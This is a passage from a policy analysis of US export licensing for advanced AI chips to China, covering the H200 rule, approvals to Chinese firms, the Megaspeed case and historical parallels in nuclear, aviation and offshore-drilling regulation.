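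In August 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their proceeds from these sales. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief told investors that month that officials had published no regulation requiring the payment, and that the company had sold no H20s to China in the quarter. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if political obstacles cleared. Its H20 sales that quarter were about $50 million, according to a summary of Nvidia's November earnings call by the software company VectorShift, and 15 percent of that would be $7.5 million.

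The H200 was a much bigger concession. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, estimates in a critical policy brief (FDD 2026) that it is six times as powerful as the other American chips China may buy. This time Trump wanted 25 percent of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips stayed off limits.

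### What an applicant had to certify

BIS would review an application case by case only if the applicant met every condition. Otherwise, it would still presume that it should refuse. The rule and law firms' guides to it, including Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* and Mayer Brown (2026), list most of the conditions. The Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* adds the cap on quantity and the ban on military use. The middle column lists checks that officials could make, but BIS has not said that it makes them all.

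| Condition | Possible check | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is below a set performance limit and was already on sale in the United States | Test by an independent American laboratory; sales records | Few, but the test covers the chip and not the buyer |
| American customers have enough supply | Order books and delivery times | The exporter holds the records, and "enough" is a matter of judgement |
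| Making chips for China takes no factory capacity from American customers | Production schedules | The main manufacturer is in Taiwan |
| China gets no more than half the quantity sold in the United States | Compare export and sales records | Depends on honest sales figures |
| The buyer screens its own customers | Read its procedures and visit | A buyer can write good procedures and ignore them |
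| The exporter identifies remote users in countries of concern | Compare the list with the buyer's accounts | The buyer keeps the accounts, and users change |
| Nobody uses the chips for military purposes | Site visits and intelligence | An inspector who sees a chip in a rack cannot tell what it is calculating |

BIS can verify the conditions about chips far more easily than those about buyers, though even the supply condition is open to dispute. In November 2025 Nvidia told investors that cloud companies had sold out of computing power. But the H200 belongs to Nvidia's older Hopper family, which brought in only about $2 billion of that quarter's $57 billion in revenue, according to VectorShift's summary, so H200s may have been plentiful while newer chips were scarce. The cap also matters, because American customers would have to buy about 1.76 million chips of the same models for China to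 receive all the chips BIS had approved by May 2026.

The rule covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that BIS still presumes it should refuse licences for chips shipped from other countries. Taiwan's TSMC makes the H200, so a chip for China has to pass through the United States first, where a laboratory can test it and the government can charge for it. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control act forbids fees for licence applications, but neither prevents a tariff on imports. On 14 January, a day after BIS released the rule, Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips.

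### The records released in November 2026

On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) released licensing records, usually kept secret, that show how BIS applied the rule. According to a BIS summary in the records, by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, counting both H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X. That was about 26 percent of the 3,444,160 chips companies had requested.

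Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took this as a sign that BIS was not approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But the share is weak evidence of careful screening, because a company that expects officials to cut its request can ask for more than it needs. The total also does not separate refusals from requests that BIS had reduced or not yet decided.

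Four of the buyers are on the Defense Department's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Position on the Pentagon's list |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | Listed since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Listed in June 2026, after BIS approved the sales |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Not listed in November 2025; on the 2026 list |
| BYD | 4,000 | Not listed in November 2025; on the 2026 list |

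The listed companies together account for 31 percent of the approved chips. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters it was "astonishing" that so many had gone to such companies and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review. His 31 percent figure covers approvals, not deliveries. The list mainly limits whom the Pentagon may do business with and does not bar exports.

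The Pentagon's suspicions were public before BIS approved the sales, so the later listings do not fully excuse BIS. News agencies had reported in November 2025 that the Pentagon wanted to add Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list, and Moolenaar, Scott and Crawford (2025), three Republican committee chairmen, cited the report in a letter to the Defense Secretary that December. The Defense Department also reviews chip licences and could have objected and appealed, but the press coverage does not show whether it did. BIS would say only that several agencies take part in such decisions.

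The committee also found that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Some of Nvidia's applications listed intermediaries that the committee suspects of being fronts for smuggling. Mast called two of them fake companies and said it would be a grave concern "if" BIS had approved sales to them, which leaves open whether it had.

### How many chips arrived

BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". In May Reuters reported that about ten Chinese companies had clearance but none had received a chip. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, and Lenovo and Foxconn were among the distributors, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia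 has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Nvidia left data-centre chip sales to China out of its forecast for the next quarter.

Sales then picked up. Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. On 17 November Nvidia said that H200s and related chips had brought in $2.4 billion in China in one quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, or roughly 9 percent of the number approved. Within days Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it still had licences to do so, according to an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

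American screening does not explain why so few chips arrived, since the licences allowed about ten times as many into China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick blamed Beijing, which he said was blocking purchases to protect Chinese chipmakers. Chinese regulators had reportedly begun issuing permits for 400,000 H200s in February, but Domino Theory describes them as hesitant to let the chips flood the market.

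### Would the sales help China more than America?

Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year in 2025. But actual revenue so far is $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of what the company expected to earn that quarter.

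Supporters also argue that selling keeps China dependent on American chips. Writing for CEPA, James Lewis, who worked on the encryption rules at Commerce, compares today's controls with the performance limit the United States set on exports of computers and processors in the 1990s. Buyers got round that limit by linking many weaker chips together, and ordinary chips improved so fast that it kept going out of date. Lewis thinks those controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry, and he expects today's to do the same. CSIS found that when the United States briefly restricted chip-design software in 2025, Beijing moved money to Chinese suppliers and still felt the urgency after the controls ended.

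Refusing to sell can backfire for this reason, but selling doesn't necessarily create dependence. A government can keep its market for domestic firms and import only what they can't yet make. Beijing seems to have done this with the H200. FDD reports that Beijing let some leading companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, buy the chips to relieve a shortage of computing power while still pushing the industry towards self-sufficiency. If so, the sales ease the shortage without weakening the demand that Huawei and other domestic firms rely on.

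The case against selling starts from the gap between American and Chinese chips. FDD considers the H200 far more advanced than any Chinese competitor. In about five months, BIS approved more chips than China made in all of 2025, even by the highest estimate that the Institute for Progress cites, and the approved chips were better. In the approval formula, both *s*, the chance that a rival would supply an equal number of chips, and *q*, the share of the American chip's harm that a rival's chip could do, are well below 100%. However, until BIS restricted the practice in November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries, which made refusing licences less effective.

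The formula also leaves something out. It counts harm only when a buyer diverts the goods, whereas a critic of these sales may object to the licensed use itself. If Tencent used every chip exactly as promised, to train better models, it would still add to China's ability to compete in AI, and the Chinese armed forces might later use those models. Let L be the expected harm from permitted use. If no rival could supply the chips, the risk limit becomes

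p* = (wB − L) / H

If the benefit is 1, the harm of a diversion is 20 and the weight is 1, as before, the limit is 5% when L is zero and 2.5% when L is 0.5. Once L reaches 1, officials should refuse even a buyer that is certain to keep its promises. Conditions on buyers can lower p but do little to reduce L. Of the conditions in the January rule, only those on quantity and performance directly affect L.

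Most of the dispute therefore depends on estimates of L, which are poor. Critics point to the buyers' links with the armed forces, but no public evidence shows that the military has used a licensed H200. The effect on training capacity is easier to show, because more and better chips allow more training, but how much a better commercial model helps an army is a guess. The Trump administration assumes a small benefit, whereas the Biden administration assumed a large one.

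### Staff and information at BIS

The January rule relies on licence conditions and on knowledge of the buyers. In a June 2025 audit, GAO found weaknesses in how BIS handled both. GAO finished the audit before the H200 decision, so its findings cover the system BIS already had in place, not how BIS handled the H200 licences.

BIS processes applications in its own unclassified computer system, while the other departments review them in Defense's classified system. BIS does not upload its background reports on foreign buyers to the Defense system, and Energy officials told the auditors that they sometimes did not know a report existed. BIS agreed that no single system held everything reviewers needed, and had asked Congress for $3.5 million to start modernising.

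The dispute over deleted conditions matters especially for China, because officials often attach conditions when technology is going there. GAO doubted that BIS's 2023 promise to take such disagreements back to the other departments would be enough, because the Operating Committee had already settled the conditions that BIS removed. Commerce accepted recommendations to give reviewers all the relevant information and to consult them before changing a condition.

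GAO also compared the bureau's workload with its staff. BIS processed 24,782 applications in fiscal year 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, a rise of 53 percent, and it added two and a half times as many names to its main trade blacklist in 2023 as in 2013. The budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but the arm of BIS that handles licensing went from 217 funded positions to 218. Most of the new posts went to enforcement and to an office that protects American communications networks from foreign suppliers. If nothing else about the work had changed, each application in 2023 would have received about a third less time than in 2013. BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted one in 2016.

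The number of applications has fallen since, and a staff shortage probably matters less for 21 very large applications than for tens of thousands of small ones. Nvidia says its licences took more than half a year. Staffing matters again once licences are granted, because someone would have to check that hundreds of thousands of chips had stayed where they were supposed to be.

Companies complain that BIS is too slow. In a March 2026 survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, CSIS found that 56 percent waited more than 180 days on average for a decision, and 54 percent had lost business because of delays. BIS reported an average of 62 days for 2025. The two findings may be consistent, because the BIS average covers every kind of product and destination, and companies with long waits had more reason to answer the survey. The delays suggest that BIS was not rushing to approve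 exports in general, although chip sales to China had the President's support.

### The President's motives

Trade promotion was among Trump's stated reasons, but he had at least two others.

The H20 reversal was a trade for rare earths. In the formula, this raises B, the benefit of approving, but does not change the weight w. An official who cared about security as much as before might accept some risk in return for metals that American weapons makers need. But CSIS argues that allies will later hesitate to join controls that Washington may bargain away. It also reports that after a second truce, reached in Busan in October 2025, the United States in effect paused all new export controls that might affect China. A trade negotiation can thus weaken screening even if no exporter asks for it.

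Bargaining explains the H200 decision less well. Trump announced it some weeks after the Busan truce, and Beijing's reluctance to let Chinese companies buy the chips suggests that getting them had not been a priority for its negotiators.

The revenue share gives the government a direct financial interest in approvals. If the 25 percent charge had applied to the whole $2.4 billion, it would have raised $600 million in one quarter. Unlike a promotion duty, the charge makes each sale less profitable for the exporter, but it does not make the chips any safer. In Biber's study, timber sales paid part of the Forest Service's own budget. Tariff money goes to the Treasury, so a licensing officer gains nothing by approving a sale. The pressure to approve falls on the President, who can pass it down to licensing officers.

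### Capture or lapse

Nvidia wanted the change and gained from it, and FDD says the December decision resulted from an agreement between the company and the administration. This partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, which allows for an industry working through elected politicians. The clearest evidence of lobbying is more recent. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review chip exports as it reviews arms sales and ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years (Bloomberg Government, *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win*, 2026). The House added the bill to the annual defence bill in July. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that by September the two companies were pressing the White House to remove or soften those provisions.

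Lobbying in September cannot have caused a decision made the previous December. The companies received about a quarter of what they asked for, on terms that required them to give up a share of their sales. A critic alleging capture would need evidence of Nvidia's dealings with the White House in 2025. Some may emerge, since Huang and Lutnick have agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee. Even proof that the White House was captured would not show that BIS had drifted, because the bureau was carrying out the President's decision.

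BIS changed its rule openly, and no rule barred it from approving a company on the Pentagon's list, so the decision was not a lapse in oversight. It would have been one if officials had skipped a check that the January rule required, for instance by accepting a certificate not backed by a laboratory test. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that BIS seemed to approve the licences "with little scrutiny", but the approvals alone do not prove that.

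A better candidate for a lapse is the sale of chips that the January rule never covered. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips such as Blackwell to any company with a parent based in China, wherever the company operates. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought such chips abroad without licences for 18 months, and that Trump officials disputed whether the loophole had ever existed. If it had, the sales were legal and the rule was poorly drafted. If it had not, the licence requirement applied all along, and any such sale would have broken a rule that BIS was responsible for enforcing.

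## Megaspeed and the enforcement of AI chip controls

BIS approved the H200 sales one application at a time. In the case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, it probably never had an application to judge. Until November 2026, a seller needed no licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China or another restricted country. Without an application to review, BIS could find a bad sale only by investigating afterwards.

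### Smuggling chips and renting them out

American investigators want to know whether Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips into China and who really owns the company, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed began as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. If it still had a Chinese parent, its suppliers would have needed a licence for every advanced chip, even those that never left Singapore.

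Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said there was "no evidence" that it had sent chips to China, and in November 2026 it said it took American export law "extremely seriously", according to the Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia are public.

Chinese companies can also use chips in a foreign data centre without importing them. An engineer in Shanghai can rent a thousand chips in Malaysia, send them data over the internet and download the finished AI model. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover this kind of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips that they were barred from buying.

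An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may discover smuggling, but won't detect a Chinese customer renting them, because no chips are missing. In the approval formula, smuggling raises *p*, the chance of diversion, whereas renting added to *L*, the harm from permitted use.

### The inquiry and the blacklisting

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed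 Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that Commerce then suspended its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request.

The two departments published this account on 17 November 2026, saying they wanted to correct inaccurate reports. They praised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick but did not say what the inspectors had found or why Commerce had not blacklisted Megaspeed. Five days earlier, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, partly over the company's ties to Megaspeed. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and within hours BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist.

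The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Megaspeed's subsidiaries. Sellers now need a licence to send them any item covered by BIS's regulations, with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place.

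Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, doubted that the listing would work. BIS had left out a footnote that it often uses to make clear that a ban covers foreign-made products containing American technology, and most Nvidia chips come from Taiwan. A BIS spokesman replied that it was now unlawful to export any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed, wherever it was made. An unnamed Commerce official added that existing rules gave BIS that authority.

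Even if BIS is right, the listing came too late to change much. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, and a new rule had just made licences compulsory for most buyers in the three countries. A listing in mid-2025 would have done more, because resellers and server makers could still supply Megaspeed without a licence then if it had no Chinese parent.

### The dispute over the delay

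On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed listed for months. He said that Commerce "has the pen" and that President Trump had made clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. That seems to conflict with Trump's decision to let China buy the H200.

Commerce formally shares the decision with other departments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's September 2025 description of the process, Commerce chairs an End-User Review Committee that also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add a company to the list. If State, Defense and the Treasury had all voted for the listing, they would have outvoted Commerce and Energy three to two. Without the Treasury, the vote could have been a tie. Nobody has said publicly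 whether the committee voted on Megaspeed before November, or whether another department formally proposed listing it. Bessent's remark suggests that Commerce, as chair, could hold the matter back.

Trump said Lutnick was being careful not to upset China, which would make the trade truce of late 2025 a more likely reason for the delay than a wish to help exporters. The Justice Department's request might also have stopped Commerce from listing Megaspeed, but EconoTimes reports only that Commerce paused its inquiry, and a listing is a separate step. Secrecy cannot explain a delay after June 2025, because agents had interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive by then.

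Mollman (2026) reports in *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* that Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, thinks Commerce should have listed Megaspeed when the inquiry began. That would have meant blacklisting the company on suspicion, but BIS needs only a risk of diversion, and it eventually listed Megaspeed on that ground.

Lawmakers are also asking whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry. The *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted BIS investigators in August 2025 and indicated that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had authorised this. An unnamed Commerce official told Mollman that Kessler had not explicitly authorised the contact beforehand. The official said that when the investigators told Kessler about it, he instructed them to continue "strictly by the book". This account does not explain why the listing took so long.

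Teter told two House committees in a closed session on 2 December that he had called after learning that Singapore authorities had questioned Megaspeed's chief executive. He said he wanted to find out what was happening and whether Nvidia could provide information, and that he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing. The committees released the transcript on 7 December. A supplier whose records BIS has requested has an innocent reason to call, so the contact alone falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. More usefully, two Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, have asked Lutnick whether Nvidia learned anything confidential about evidence, targets or planned penalties.

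On the public record, the delay was not a lapse in oversight. BIS carried out a site check, and no published evidence shows that it missed a deadline or skipped a required step. In November, Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have given Commerce 30 days to decide on Megaspeed and imposed restrictions in the meantime. But if Megaspeed failed the June 2025 inspection and BIS guidance required staff to act, as it did for Chinese parties that failed checks, doing nothing would have been a lapse.

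Lutnick may have to answer some of these questions under oath. He agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December and then withdrew. ChinaTechNews' *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called the withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling" and threatened to compel him to appear. Lutnick then agreed to appear on 17 December. *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the committee first planned a sworn, transcribed interview, but on 3 December the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced a public hearing. An unnamed White House official told Mollman that Trump has complete confidence in Lutnick.

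### The November rule

On 16 November, a week before the blacklisting, BIS filed a rule that restricts renting and requires licences for chip sales to five more countries.

| | Renting to Chinese companies | Sales to five more countries |
|---|---|---|
| When a seller needs a licence | It knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere, that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | The chips are going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand |
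| Main exemption | Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the seller reports the sale |
| In force from | 19 November 2026, with 90 days for existing data centres to get a licence | 19 November 2026 |

The 90-day period ends on 17 February 2027. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, some shipments already in transit have a 30-day grace period, and the public can comment until 19 January.

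A "large amount" of computing power means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores just under 16,000 by Nvidia's published specifications, so the limit is about 760 H200s. Data centres that work together as one system count as a single site. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, although it would struggle to train one large model across all of them.

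An operator that starts serving Chinese companies after buying its chips also needs a licence once it passes the limit. This brings some renting under the same rules as diversion, but BIS will depend on operators to find out who owns their customers and to report honestly what the chips are used for. BIS will review applications to supply these data centres case by case, so it could still allow much of the renting to continue.

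The rule also formally cancelled a January 2025 rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, that would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide. Companies and allied governments had protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Biden rule. BIS thus deliberately gave up the chance to screen many sales to Singapore in advance, and took it back for five countries 18 months later. The change may not have affected Megaspeed much, because Commerce already suspected the company in 2024 and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025.

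### Who directs BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy at the White House. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own rules.

The Treasury and the council had probably been working on the rule for some time before BIS announced it in a notice dated 15 November, two days after Bessent's criticism. The rule amends ten parts of the export regulations, too many to draft in two days, and Wiley calls it "long-awaited". The timing makes the announcement look like a public defeat for Lutnick, but the quarrel may only have hastened the rule's release. Commerce may also have wanted exporters and Beijing to blame someone else.

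BIS staff at Commerce still answer questions about the rule and will judge the licence applications. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Other parts of the government can therefore write BIS's rules, but they have less control over how BIS applies them, and a preference for exports would be hardest to see there.

Instructions from above loosened the screening of chips in the case of the H200 and tightened it this time. In both cases, what the White House wanted mattered more than BIS's position in a department that promotes trade. The Treasury cannot be relied on to protect security either. It has its own economic interests, and Bessent has since said that Nvidia's chip exports need no further restrictions. Even the announcement of the rule repeated that the United States is committed to promoting American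 technology around the world.

### Evidence that enforcement has not collapsed

Commerce and Justice still appear to be pursuing chip smugglers. According to their joint statement, prosecutors under Trump have charged 17 people in six investigations involving chips worth billions of dollars. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) describes a Houston case in which a businessman and his company pleaded guilty and the government seized $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send American-assembled AI servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October they arrested the owner of a Californian technology company, accusing him of smuggling more than $300 million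 worth of servers. The charges, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), have not yet been tested in court.

These cases are also evidence of large-scale diversion. A rise in prosecutions can mean that investigators are working harder, that more people are smuggling, or both.

Fines have risen too, though the size of the increase depends on the comparison. The two departments claim an eighteen-fold increase over the Biden administration across all export control cases. A summary of CSIS research, posted on Newsroom America, puts fines at three times their recent average. Both figures may be right, since a few very large settlements can dominate a year's total.

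Two CSIS publications contrast most sharply with the picture of a captured agency. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), written by CSIS and University of Georgia researchers and published a few days before the Megaspeed quarrel became public, describes a Commerce Department that is stressing enforcement and engaging less with industry. An earlier CSIS article, *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), similarly reports that the government has slowed its training and outreach for exporters while raising penalties. An office that had drifted towards serving exporters would more likely expand outreach and lower penalties.

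However, less contact with industry can weaken screening. BIS relies on companies to recognise suspicious buyers, and the November rule gives data centres and chip sellers more of this work. Smaller companies without export lawyers will struggle to do this well if BIS no longer trains them.

A government can also enforce its chip controls strictly while promoting exports. Prosecutors can punish people who break the rules even as the President loosens those rules, as he did for the H200. A department can count arrests and fines as well as export deals, so under Biber's theory it will put more effort into these than into checks such as working out who owns a data-centre company before the company buys chips.

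## What happens when promotion and screening are separated

After the quarrel over Megaspeed, some senators want to take export controls away from the Commerce Department. Congress has separated promotion from screening before, most thoroughly in nuclear power, where one agency had built up the industry, encouraged its exports and also licensed them.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors and made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating the new industry. The Commission also ran much of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which offered other countries reactors, fuel and training if they promised to use them peacefully. In 1961 the Commission put its regulators under a separate director, but regulators and promoters still answered to the same five commissioners.

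By the early 1970s critics were accusing the Commission of playing down doubts about reactor safety. In 1973 President Nixon, who wanted an agency to research every kind of energy, proposed dividing the Commission. The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 abolished it. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor safety and the licensing of reactor and fuel exports, with no duty to promote either. Research, nuclear weapons and the sale of enriched uranium went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

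India had tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Canada had supplied the research reactor that made the plutonium, and the United States had sold India heavy water to run it. The American contract of 1956 limited the water to peaceful purposes but did not provide for inspections, and India called its explosion peaceful. The terms were weak, but officials had not skipped a required check. The Commission's wish to spread reactors may explain the terms, but the United States also wanted India's friendship in the Cold War, and hardly anyone in 1956 was discussing "peaceful" nuclear explosions.

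The test shaped the export law that followed, though it came too late to prompt the split. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 barred sales of reactors and fuel to countries such as India unless they accepted international inspection of all their nuclear sites. Existing customers had about two years to comply. Under the act, the State Department gives the government's view of an export, and then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides. If the commissioners refuse, the President can overrule them by executive order. Congress could then block the order if both houses objected.

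India refused the inspections. In May 1980 the commissioners voted 5–0 against sending about 38 tons of uranium fuel to Tarapur, a power station that American companies had built. President Carter overruled them in June, arguing that if the United States refused, it would lose its influence over India's nuclear programme, including the used fuel already at Tarapur. The House voted 298–98 to stop the shipment, but the Senate voted 48–46 to allow it, so the sale could go ahead.

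The separate agency had applied the law and was overruled, but its independence still mattered because Carter had to sign a public order and members of Congress had to vote on it. When President Trump opened the way for H200 sales to China, the public did not learn which companies had been approved until a House committee released the records.

Departments that promote trade kept control of some nuclear exports. The National Research Council notes that the Energy Department shares nuclear licensing with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Energy Department also promotes American reactors, and it decides, with the State Department's agreement, whether companies may share nuclear know-how abroad. Between late 2017 and early 2019, it approved seven such transfers to Saudi Arabia and kept them secret at the companies' request.

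Commerce kept control of dual-use goods that could help build a bomb. From 1985 to 1990 it approved 771 dual-use licences for Iraq, worth $1.5 billion, though companies shipped only some of the goods. Some buyers were part of Iraq's weapons programmes. The United States was supporting Iraq against Iran for most of that time, so Commerce was also following the President's foreign policy.

The split also did not quickly change attitudes at the new regulator, which inherited the old Commission's regulatory staff. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how the staff worked.

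### Aviation and offshore drilling

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, had a legal duty to promote civil aviation from its creation in 1958. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of going easy on a fast-growing airline. That October Congress made safety the agency's highest priority and deleted the word "promoting" from its duties. But the negotiators who settled the final text wanted to remove the appearance of a conflict, and wrote that they did not expect the FAA's organisation or functions to change. The law still requires the FAA to encourage the development of civil aviation.

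Fatal airline crashes in the United States became much rarer over the next twenty years, but they had already been getting rarer for decades, and they became rarer in other countries too. The FAA also remained close to industry after the change. In 2008 Congress heard that an FAA supervisor had let Southwest Airlines keep flying jets that were overdue for crack inspections. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, House investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. This is a poor test of separation because Congress changed the wording of the law but did not reorganise the FAA.

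The government went further with the Minerals Management Service, an Interior Department agency that leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and enforced safety rules. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) says that within a month the department decided to split the agency, apparently assuming that its conflicting jobs had made the accident more likely. Separate offices then took over leasing, revenue and safety.

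According to The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010), a consultant warned the Minerals Management Service six years before the disaster that the device meant to stop blowouts might fail in deep water, but the agency required no changes. Its staff had also accepted gifts, and sometimes sex and drugs, from oil companies. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) blamed both the agency and BP, which was drilling the well, and called the disaster entirely preventable.

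The political scientist Carrigan (2017), in *Structured to Fail?*, doubts that the double mandate was to blame. His book also covers the Federal Reserve and Japan's nuclear regulator, whose competing missions drew similar criticism after the financial crisis and the Fukushima accident. He looks most closely at offshore drilling, where the Minerals Management Service already kept its revenue collectors apart from its regulators. The collectors worked mainly in Colorado, under a different manager, and the worst misconduct took place in their office. Carrigan argues that presidents and Congress wanted more drilling and that the agency complied.

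The blog post *Why Agencies Fail* makes the same point about permits. It argues that in speeding them up, the agency was doing what members of Congress from the Gulf states expected. This resembles Biber's account of the Forest Service, whose overseers kept asking for timber. If the post is right, dividing the agency would not have prevented the spill.

This may not be the whole explanation. The same part of the agency handled leasing and safety, while another part handled revenue. Some of the inspectors who took gifts worked in Louisiana and dealt directly with the companies they inspected. Political pressure for drilling may also be easier to resist in an office whose only job is safety.

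Carrigan's statistics are less favourable to double mandates than his case study. Like his book, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018) uses scores that the White House budget office gave to federal programmes under President George W. Bush. Regulators that also did other work scored worse on average than those that only regulated. But the scores measured management as well as results, and Congress did not assign additional missions at random, so agencies with several missions may have had harder ones to begin with. Carrigan concludes that combining missions can still be the better choice when the work needs close coordination.

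The record since the split does not show whether it improved safety. The Gulf has had no spill of comparable size, but the old agency had only one in 28 years. At that rate, the chance of 15 years without one would be almost 60 percent even if nothing had improved. GAO reported in 2016 that the new safety bureau's reorganisation had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated accidents and enforced its rules.

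### Moving or merging the licensing office

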